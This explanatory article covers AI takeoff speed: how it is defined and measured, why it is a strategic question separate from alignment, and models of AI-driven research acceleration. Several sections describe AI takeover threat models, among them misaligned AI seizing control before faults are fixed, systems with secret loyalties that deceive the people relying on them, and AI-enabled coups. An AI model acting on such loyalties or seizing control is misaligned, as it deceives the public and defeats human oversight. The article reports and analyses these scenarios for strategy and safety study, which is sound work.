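# AI takeoff as a strategic question distinct from AI safety research

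## What is an AI takeoff, and how is its speed described?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that roughly match human researchers to AI systems that far exceed them. Its speed is described by how long the transition takes, which can be measured only once the start and end points are defined. The idea belongs to AI strategy, the study of how advanced AI might arrive, who would have it first and how much time other people would have to react. A society with only ten weeks between the two points would mostly have to rely on what it had prepared beforehand, without the time that ten years would give it to pass laws, run experiments and revise its plans.

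A timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach a stated milestone. *1.6 Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns whether its abilities and effects then grow over years or days.

The milestone is often transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, built its AI funding around this term, but Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. The definition is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that even concrete examples, such as AI that outperforms people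 in a wide array of jobs, leave open what it would take for such systems to change society on that scale. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI numerically, as software that would make the world economy's growth rate ten times higher if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Technical safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and checking that they do. Much of it concerns alignment, which means that an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend.

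Timelines and takeoff speed can vary independently. If AI first matches human researchers in 2050 and far exceeds them three months later, governments have decades to prepare but only those three months to respond to the actual systems. If AI matches human researchers in 2028 but doesn't far exceed them until 2040, governments have very little time to prepare but then have twelve years to study working systems, pass laws and repeal any that work badly.

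Most forecasters expect timelines and takeoff speed to be correlated, though they disagree about the direction. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes soon. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a person.) Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects the reverse, that if full automation of AI research arrives only in 2045, takeoff will probably be slower than if it had come early. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model for Open Philanthropy also suggests that an earlier takeoff would be faster, because in that model an AGI that is easy to build tends to come with a quick takeoff.

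### From Good's explosion to Christiano's slow takeoff

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument describes a feedback loop without specifying its speed, so an explosion of this kind might take an afternoon or a century.

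In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter from the same year, lists the three classes: a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The classes leave gaps (a three-week takeoff fits none of them), but the unclear start and end points are a bigger problem. AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), noted that writers on the subject generally leave it ambiguous what would count as a takeoff having occurred.

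In 2018, alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more exact definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.

"Slow" is relative here. At 3% annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and if a one-year doubling followed directly, the world economy would quadruple in five years. Christiano thought the gap between AI that could produce 50% annual growth and AI that could produce 100% would probably last years, not months or decades. In Bostrom's scheme, that is closer to a moderate takeoff than a slow one.

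AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for abrupt accelerations, meaning periods in which the economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for those periods rest on little data, so the finding mainly shows that no such acceleration has happened since 3000 BC.

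A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense also implies that AI transforms the world earlier than it would in a fast takeoff. People who hold the fast view expect weaker systems to be of limited use until some late advance, so the world would still look fairly ordinary just before the most powerful AI arrives. Christiano expected very powerful AI to come before the most powerful systems and be widely used, so the world would already be in upheaval when the most powerful systems arrived.

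Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the fast view, attacked this framing in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate. He objected that "earlier" holds only if both sides expect superintelligence at the same date, and that they do not. Drawn properly, he argued, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own height later. The objection is fair about calendar dates, but it leaves intact the claim that large effects on the world come before superintelligence. Christiano was not certain of that claim either, and still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

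### Speed and continuity

A takeoff is continuous if AI capability passes through the intermediate levels rather than skipping them, and a continuous takeoff can be very fast. For example, a hyperbolic curve has a growth rate that keeps rising, so it becomes almost vertical without a break. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, called such trends "continuous, but fast".

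Christiano expected both smoother progress and longer timelines than the fast camp did, and people began to say "slow" when they meant "smooth". Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that newcomers, including policymakers, would think "slow" meant extra time. Raemon thought a smooth takeoff might well take *less* calendar time, since AI would be helping to build AI throughout and not only near the end, and suggested the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

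Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one plots, because an underlying factor can rise gradually while the result people care about changes abruptly. Yudkowsky observed that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Go-playing program AlphaGo used mostly familiar techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

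Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build technology, so that ability could rise sharply as a side effect. AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so usefulness should grow more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a fairly small change in a mind's design can open up many domains at once. Christiano's answer is a good reason not to predict AI's future from the history of apes, but it does not show that AI's usefulness will rise smoothly. The two never agreed on which outcome to expect by default.

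### Economic output as a yardstick

A major advantage of measuring takeoff speed by output is that statistical offices already publish the figures. But whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can depend on smaller differences than those labels suggest. A reply in the discussion of the online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* uses a toy economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, AI output triples every year, and human output stays fixed at 1. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01, so the economy had almost exactly doubled over those four years, which puts the case on Christiano's borderline between slow and fast takeoff.

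A small change in the growth rate of AI output can determine whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, the economy nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow. At fourfold growth, the economy rises by only about half in those four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though none of these economies contains a jump of any kind.

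Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI Impacts study, objects more fundamentally that the decisive events may be over before economic growth speeds up. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Some set of AI abilities would bring about that point after some delay, but nobody has shown that the same abilities would speed up the economy, or that the delay would be the same.

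The economy could lag for several reasons. Faster world growth requires new products, new factories and AI cheap enough to replace ordinary workers, and established firms will resist. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run could never transform retail, but it might steer a political faction. A misaligned system might only need to persuade officials that a defective safety method had worked. Rival powers could also keep their best technology for themselves, and much of it would then never reach the market.

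Kokotajlo's historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on much the same path as in antiquity. Growth didn't pick up sharply until around 1850. Christiano disputed this reading because Britain's population growth had risen from about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. That was very fast for the premodern world, so an alert observer could have seen the change under way. Kokotajlo conceded that the precedent was weaker than it had looked but kept his main conclusion. Christiano also kept his, partly because AI products may have such short development cycles that they reach the economy before much stronger systems exist.

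Kokotajlo's argument shows that the point of no return and the acceleration of growth are only loosely linked, so output is a poor warning sign. It does not establish which comes first, and Kokotajlo allowed that the point of no return might come years after growth accelerates. Measured output can also miss the size of a change. If AI makes half of what people buy vastly cheaper and barely affects the other half, measured output will be nearly the same whether the first half became ten times cheaper or ten thousand times.

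Economic output is a good measure of whether AI has spread from laboratories to ordinary firms and households on a scale that voters and finance ministries would notice, and no company can inflate it with a good demonstration. This bears directly on Christiano's claim about upheaval. Kokotajlo would rather judge slowness by the conditions before the point of no return: whether there are warning shots (visible failures that show a larger danger while there is still time to respond), whether many people are aware of the risk, whether there are several different projects and kinds of system, and how strange the world has already become. Those conditions are closer to what people worry about but, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, much harder to measure.

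### Capability and old-pace progress

Davidson measured takeoff by AI capability, as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to switch and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. The measure therefore does not depend on how quickly organisations actually adopt AI, but nobody can observe it directly. Davidson called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary, but noted that one success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and that AI might already be close to transformative at 50%.

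The measured length of a takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson's median estimate was 3 years for tasks across the whole economy and 5 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research estimate is longer because that work may be easier to automate, so the measured period can start sooner. The uncertainty in both estimates is far larger than the difference between them. For the whole economy, Davidson's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile ran from about four months to 20 years.

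The third yardstick is old-pace progress, which measures progress by the time it would have taken before AI sped up research. If a calendar year brings what would once have taken ten, the rate is ten old-pace years per year. The measure usually refers to progress in AI itself, but Cotra applies it to physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields, the fast view is that AI software would improve enormously within months while physical technology hardly changed, and then centuries' worth of inventions would arrive in months or less. The slow view is that AI would also have to automate the factories and chip plants, and the inventions would arrive over years. In Wilbin's interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan...* (2026), Cotra saw a good chance that by 2050 the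 world will have made something like 10,000 years of progress instead of 25.

Old-pace years convey well what it would be like to live through a takeoff. But they depend on a comparison with the progress the same researchers would have made without AI, and the rate of progress differs by field.

### Agreeing on the facts, disagreeing on "fast"

The same takeoff can receive very different labels depending on how its speed is measured. In a hypothetical example, AI matches human researchers at the start of 2030 and far exceeds them by the middle of 2031. Its abilities rise month by month without a sudden jump, and those eighteen months contain as much AI progress as fifteen years at the earlier pace. World output grows by 3% a year through 2033 and then doubles during 2034.

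| Way of judging | What it picks out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's classes | Eighteen months from start to end | Moderate |
| Christiano's definition | No four-year doubling before the one-year doubling | Fast |
| Continuity | No leap in ability | Smooth, or "slow" in loose usage |
| Old-pace progress | Ten years of AI progress per calendar year | Fast by ordinary standards, though there is no agreed cut-off |

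Four people could accept every date and figure in that history and still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast. Davidson's report likewise gives different takeoff lengths from a single set of beliefs, with a best guess of less than one year from AGI to superintelligence in addition to the medians of 3 and 5 years. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that measuring from a later starting point gives a shorter takeoff because early AI systems speed up research a little, while later ones do most of it.

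Agreeing on when a takeoff starts, when it ends and how to measure it resolves disagreements like these, but not the one Cotra considers the main source of disagreement about AI risk. Many people now expect AGI within a few years, as the people most worried about AI risk do, but don't expect a takeoff. They think AGI will speed up research only modestly, or just keep it from stagnating.

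## Why is takeoff a different question from making AI safe?

People who study takeoff ask how much time there is to react, which abilities come first, and who has them. Knowing that an AI system does what its makers intend doesn't answer these questions. Even if a company convinced everyone that its newest model follows instructions faithfully, that wouldn't show whether a rival is two months or two years behind, or whether AI will help people design vaccines before it helps them design pathogens.

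The tools differ too. To make a model behave better, researchers train it differently, test it for deception and monitor it with other models. To change how a takeoff goes, governments can limit the pace of development, negotiate with rival countries or make companies disclose what their unreleased systems can do. Some measures do both. A law that forbids a company to release a model until it passes safety tests ensures the model is checked and also slows the company down.

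Safety researchers can test a model repeatedly, change its training and test it again, but nobody can rerun a takeoff. Nor has anyone yet observed one from start to finish. Estimates of its speed therefore rely on growth economics, trends in computing power and research output, and exercises in which people play out the decisions of companies and governments. This evidence is weaker, and judging it takes different expertise. An expert in training models may not know how fast the chip industry can expand or whether two governments would keep an agreement.

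### Aligned or misaligned, fast or slow

Takeoff is worth studying separately because good alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The table below shows what can still go wrong. In it, "fast" means a few months and "slow" means ten years or more.

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI** | A small group uses obedient AI to seize power, or new weapons and crises come faster than governments can make decisions | Competition pushes people out of one decision after another, and wealth and power gather in few hands |
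| **Misaligned AI** | AI takes control before anyone can find the fault and correct it | Warnings appear, but people ignore them or already depend on the faulty systems |

The main argument for treating takeoff separately from AI safety is that a fast takeoff could go badly even if AI is aligned, because the people whose intentions it follows may intend something terrible. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They might have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, or exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires. They might also build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. Secret loyalties are partly an alignment failure, because the system deceives most of the people who rely on it, and better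 tests might expose them. But an openly obedient workforce is not an alignment failure, because the AI does exactly what the person in charge wants.

Coups and crackdowns have always needed many people's help, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to journalists. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, worries in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) about AI systems that would do none of these things if a government sent them after its opponents. He doesn't think that giving AI a good enough character to refuse can work as the main defence. A model on a classified network gets only the information its operators give it, whereas a tax inspector can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours. Governments will also press for models that refuse less in sensitive work, because they need predictable behaviour there.

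Barak would rather give strong AI to the people who oversee governments, including legislators, judges, journalists and ordinary citizens. Legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch. They might catch up over ten years, but probably not in three months.

A slow takeoff with aligned AI can still end badly. Companies and ministries that hand decisions to AI may outcompete those that keep people in charge, so people could lose their influence through a long series of choices that each looked sensible. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines a smooth takeoff in which superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything) turns out somewhat nice, though nobody has fully solved alignment, and guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. "Somewhat nice" falls between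 the two rows of the table, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also accepts that solving alignment, as he defines it, isn't enough on its own where competitive pressure continues.

A slow takeoff gives people chances to notice and correct misalignment. Barak pictures AI that continuously helps to build its successors, with its level of misalignment changing along the way. Barak expects that level to shrink or grow, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed constant. If it grows over ten years, people may catch it in time, but by then they may also be relying on the faulty systems to run hospitals and to judge whether the next system is safe. If it grows over ten weeks, AI might take control before human researchers have explained the first odd test result.

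Using AI to carry out a coup would also give misaligned AI a good opportunity to seize power for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people who use AI to seize a country have to trust it with the job and can't easily have human staff check on it.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse give a much fuller account of what could go wrong with aligned AI. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and that much of the resulting danger would have nothing to do with misalignment. They reject the view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, with humanity permanently losing power if it fails and AI solving every other problem if it succeeds.

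Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls roughly tenfold and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. The growth in AI effort hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

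Research progress speeds up by much less than research effort, because researchers find the easy ideas first and people working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, or nearly double every year. Even in their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement, research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

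Ten million is so much larger than 600 that the conclusion could hold even if the growth rates were badly wrong. It is less certain that more thinking would produce technology as quickly, because drug trials take time and particle physicists need accelerators as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for such delays. They add that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics, computing and simulation could provide much of the century's worth of progress. This supports their claim about average progress better than their claims about the dangers they go on to list. Even if mathematics advanced by a century in ten years, new weapons might take much longer because they also need laboratories and factories.

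MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

This history involves no misaligned AI. But Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Faster technology doesn't make people think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

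### What can wait for superintelligence

A sceptic could accept all of this and still work only on alignment, reasoning that a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems would never matter, while people could ask an aligned one to solve them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. There is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They would also postpone most work on advanced nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late. But a problem can't wait if it arrives before superintelligence can help with it, or if the best chance to deal with it passes before then. AI takeover is one problem that arrives too early. The table lists the others that they think can't wait.

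| Challenge | What could go wrong | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals | It may arrive too early |
| Public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or makes them too suspicious to accept good advice | It may arrive too early |
| Concentration of power | AI soldiers and officials obey one leader, or a company turns a short lead into lasting dominance | It may arrive too early, and chances to prevent it pass early |
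| Competitive pressure | Countries that neglect safety outgrow careful ones | Chances pass early |
| Value lock-in | AI supporters whose loyalty never wavers keep a regime's values in force indefinitely | Chances pass early |
| Digital minds | Companies build vast numbers of AI systems that may be able to suffer, with no agreed protections | Chances pass early |
| Space | The first country or company to reach resources beyond Earth keeps them | Chances pass early |

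Their list also includes developments nobody has yet imagined, and also abundance, because leaders might fail to share the enormous wealth AI could produce.

The timing of power grabs matters because a group with moderately capable AI could take over a country before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence when it came. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than overcome everyone by itself.

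Chances to act can pass early because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians serve fixed terms, so those in office when a short takeoff begins will probably still be in office when it ends. Precedents also last a long time. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, the previous major agreement on outer space had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expected new space agreements by around 2027.

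Bargains become harder to reach once it is clear who is winning. Today, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so they might promise to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to make such a promise.

Early work can also determine who gets help from superintelligence, and how soon. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. If the rules on access take a year to change, a government could go through an entire takeoff without the AI advice private firms were getting.

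The deferral test depends on the order in which AI gains its abilities, and MacAskill and Moorhouse can only make informed guesses about that. If AI became good at stopping pandemics well before it could help anyone start one, engineered pathogens might become a problem that can wait. Alignment research won't settle the order, so applying the test also requires studying takeoff.

### Speed as a deadline for safety research

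Someone could accept that takeoff speed matters and still regard it as part of the safety problem. Researchers need time to find and fix faults in AI systems, and a fast takeoff gives them less. On this view, an estimate of takeoff speed would only be an estimate of how much time safety researchers have.

Safety work takes time, which is a good reason to care about speed, but it isn't the only one. Even if every AI company received a perfect and free alignment method tomorrow, it would still matter whether takeoff lasted three months or ten years. Three months would be too short to negotiate a treaty or to stockpile protective equipment against a new pathogen, and the missile crisis would still be compressed into 31 hours.

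Treating speed as a deadline also makes it easy to overlook how safety work affects takeoff. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that much alignment research speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence gives people power and makes dangerous technology much easier to develop, whether or not the AI ever escapes control. If he is right, a successful alignment method could leave less time to deal with other problems.

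Measures against one danger can make another worse. Barak observes that some risks call for tighter control, such as limiting who may use the best models or read the research behind them. But the risk that a few people take power calls for wider access and more openness. Someone who thinks only about the safety deadline will tend to favour control, and may not notice that it can help a few people take power.

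### Is misaligned superintelligence fatal at any speed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raise a more serious difficulty. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say a very fast takeoff is fairly likely but that their conclusion doesn't depend on it. In their view, AI only has to keep improving until it surpasses people, and how long that takes doesn't much matter.

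Speed still affects when Yudkowsky and Soares think people should act. They think it would be reckless to wait until AI is slightly better than humans at everything, because a takeoff might leave very little time after that. To illustrate how suddenly progress can speed up, they note that our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest.

If they are right, fast and slow takeoffs with misaligned AI have the same outcome, and nobody yet knows how to build aligned AI. The other challenges would then matter only in the unlikely event that humanity survived. The value of working on them therefore depends heavily on how likely AI takeover is. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1% expects the other challenges to matter in 99% of futures. At 60%, they matter in 40% of futures, so work on them is worth about 0.4 times as much, all else equal.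 At 95%, it is worth about a twentieth as much.

MacAskill suggested a takeover risk of 1% to 40% in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The value of work on other challenges changes by less than a factor of two across that range. The risk would have to be close to certain for alignment to displace all other work.

Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, that such certainty does depend on how takeoff goes. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity will get only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this follows only if superintelligence is radically different from earlier AI. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, researchers can learn from failures in similar but weaker systems.

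*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that practice helps but can't replace the real test. It compares the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth, which engineers might have only one chance to deflect, even using everything they know about spacecraft. Slow progress also doesn't guarantee that a method that worked on Monday's AI will work on Tuesday's. In the discussion of the piece, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but maintained that the book's scenario makes no sense without a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems.

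As the asteroid comparison suggests, there may be no second attempt, however slowly AI develops, but the first could still have a good chance of success. Engineers who have ten years of relevant failures to learn from should do better than engineers who have ten weeks, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees that going slowly helps. To show that speed makes no difference, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that no realistic amount of experience would be enough.

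Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, considers this the main gap in the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with today's techniques in today's world. But by the time anyone builds it, powerful AI may have been around for years, and researchers may have far more experience with systems that do harmful things nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that this wouldn't change the outcome, yet they hardly discuss it. Shlegeris thinks most effort should go into opportunities to reduce risk before superintelligence is built.

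The remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose also weakens the idea that alignment is all that matters. They want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI worldwide, and would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. *The Problem* takes a similar position, calling for rapid government action because it expects extinction. These measures aim to control the pace of AI through treaties and chip inspections, and they become more important as alignment looks more hopeless.

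### If takeoff took only days

In a takeoff lasting only days, the two questions would be nearly the same. Suppose AI matched human researchers on Monday and far exceeded them by Friday. No legislature could pass a considered law in that time, and no safety team could retrain the system and test it properly. Almost everything would depend on whether the system was aligned on Monday. Disclosure rules and treaties would matter only if they had already changed which system first matched human researchers, or who controlled it. Very few of MacAskill and Moorhouse's challenges would have time to arise before superintelligence, so the sceptic's advice to concentrate on alignment would look much better.

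Someone would still have given the system its instructions. Whether an aligned superintelligence served the public, a president or a company would depend on what people had arranged beforehand. Who controls AI is therefore a separate question from whether it is safe, however fast the takeoff. If a takeoff lasts long enough for people to act during it, how much time they have and which abilities AI gains first also matter in practice.

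MacAskill's best guess, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years did before, which would leave people some time. He gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and data speed up progress without more chips. He also thinks that how people govern an intelligence explosion matters much more than when it happens.

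Many decisions still require both kinds of knowledge. For example, a government might consider merging the leading AI companies into a single project. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that this could reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but increase the risk that a few people take power. Safety researchers can help estimate how much the extra caution would be worth. The government would also need to know how long the project would stay ahead of foreign rivals, and who could stop its leaders from misusing the AI they built.

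## What determines how fast a takeoff would go?

The speed of a takeoff depends mainly on how much AI helps build better AI and how long each round of improvement takes. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls any such loop recursive self-improvement, even if people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon run out. The loop could make progress explode, speed it up moderately or make hardly any difference.

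AI has already sped up AI development in small ways. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. On a three-month training run, that saves about a day.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the effect could become much larger. As AI systems improve, they can do more AI research tasks, and do them faster, which in effect gives a company a larger research staff. That staff finds better algorithms and training data, which make the next AI system more capable or cheaper to run. The company then runs the new system on the same chips, and the effective staff grows again.

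Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a single company could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction.

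This estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need about as much computing power to run as current systems, and that OpenAI would use all its computing power for research instead of serving customers. But even a hundredth of the central figure would be 200,000 researchers, far more than the thousands the leading companies employ.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from an AI system to its improved successor. It varies widely depending on what the AI is improving.

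Software is the quickest to improve. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding program that lets a model use tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months.

AI can also design better chips for existing factories, but the factories then have to make them and companies have to install them in data centres. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

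New ways of producing chips can take even longer. Ord says, for example, that it could take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

A feedback loop can run quickly but improve AI only a little. Ord expects that an AI agent that only redesigned its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements, because the model inside it would stay the same. The software loop as a whole is both fast and broad, so most research on takeoff speed is about what would happen if AI improved its own software while the number of chips stayed fixed.

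### The standard model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software. The simplest measure is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
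- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

In Jones's model the researchers are people. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour becomes L = C·A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Putting this into the equation gives:

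dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate g, the proportional rate at which software improves:

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, each doubling of A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ. It also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if β is larger.

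Researchers summarise this balance as the returns to research effort, r, but they define r differently. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines it as λ/β, as do Chan and colleagues, while Ord defines it as 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, r is 1.5 by the first definition and 1.3 by Ord's. Both equal 1 exactly when λ equals β, so they always give the same answer about whether progress accelerates. In the long run, each doubling of research labour produces λ/β doublings of software quality.

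The equation L = C·A treats better AI as more AI of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound on an intelligence explosion, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter whenever that helped more. Chan and colleagues similarly observe that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would add more to research than the equation implies.

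### How quickly progress could accelerate

The model also gives a timescale. With C fixed, the growth rate g changes according to dg/dt = (λ−β)g², so 1/g falls by λ−β every year. Progress becomes ten times faster when 1/g reaches a tenth of its starting value, which takes 0.9/((λ−β)g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate.

Suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and software initially grows at a rate of 1 per year, which means doubling about every eight months. The growth rate is ten times higher after 0.9/0.3, or three years, and becomes infinite four months later. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. The infinity, called a singularity or vertical asymptote, only marks a date by which something outside the model must have intervened.

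Real estimates of r are scarce. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take 17 months. By then, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

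The formula above gives 15 months for the same values, because it lets progress speed up within each doubling and stops at exactly tenfold. The difference is trivial compared with the effect of r. The table keeps β and the starting speed the same and changes only λ.

| r (λ/β) | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 6 months |
| 1.39 (the average used by Chan and colleagues) | 15 months |
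| 1.2 | 2 years and 5 months |
| 1.1 | Nearly 5 years |
| 1.0 | Never, as the pace stays constant |
| 0.9 | Never, as the pace halves in about 5 years |

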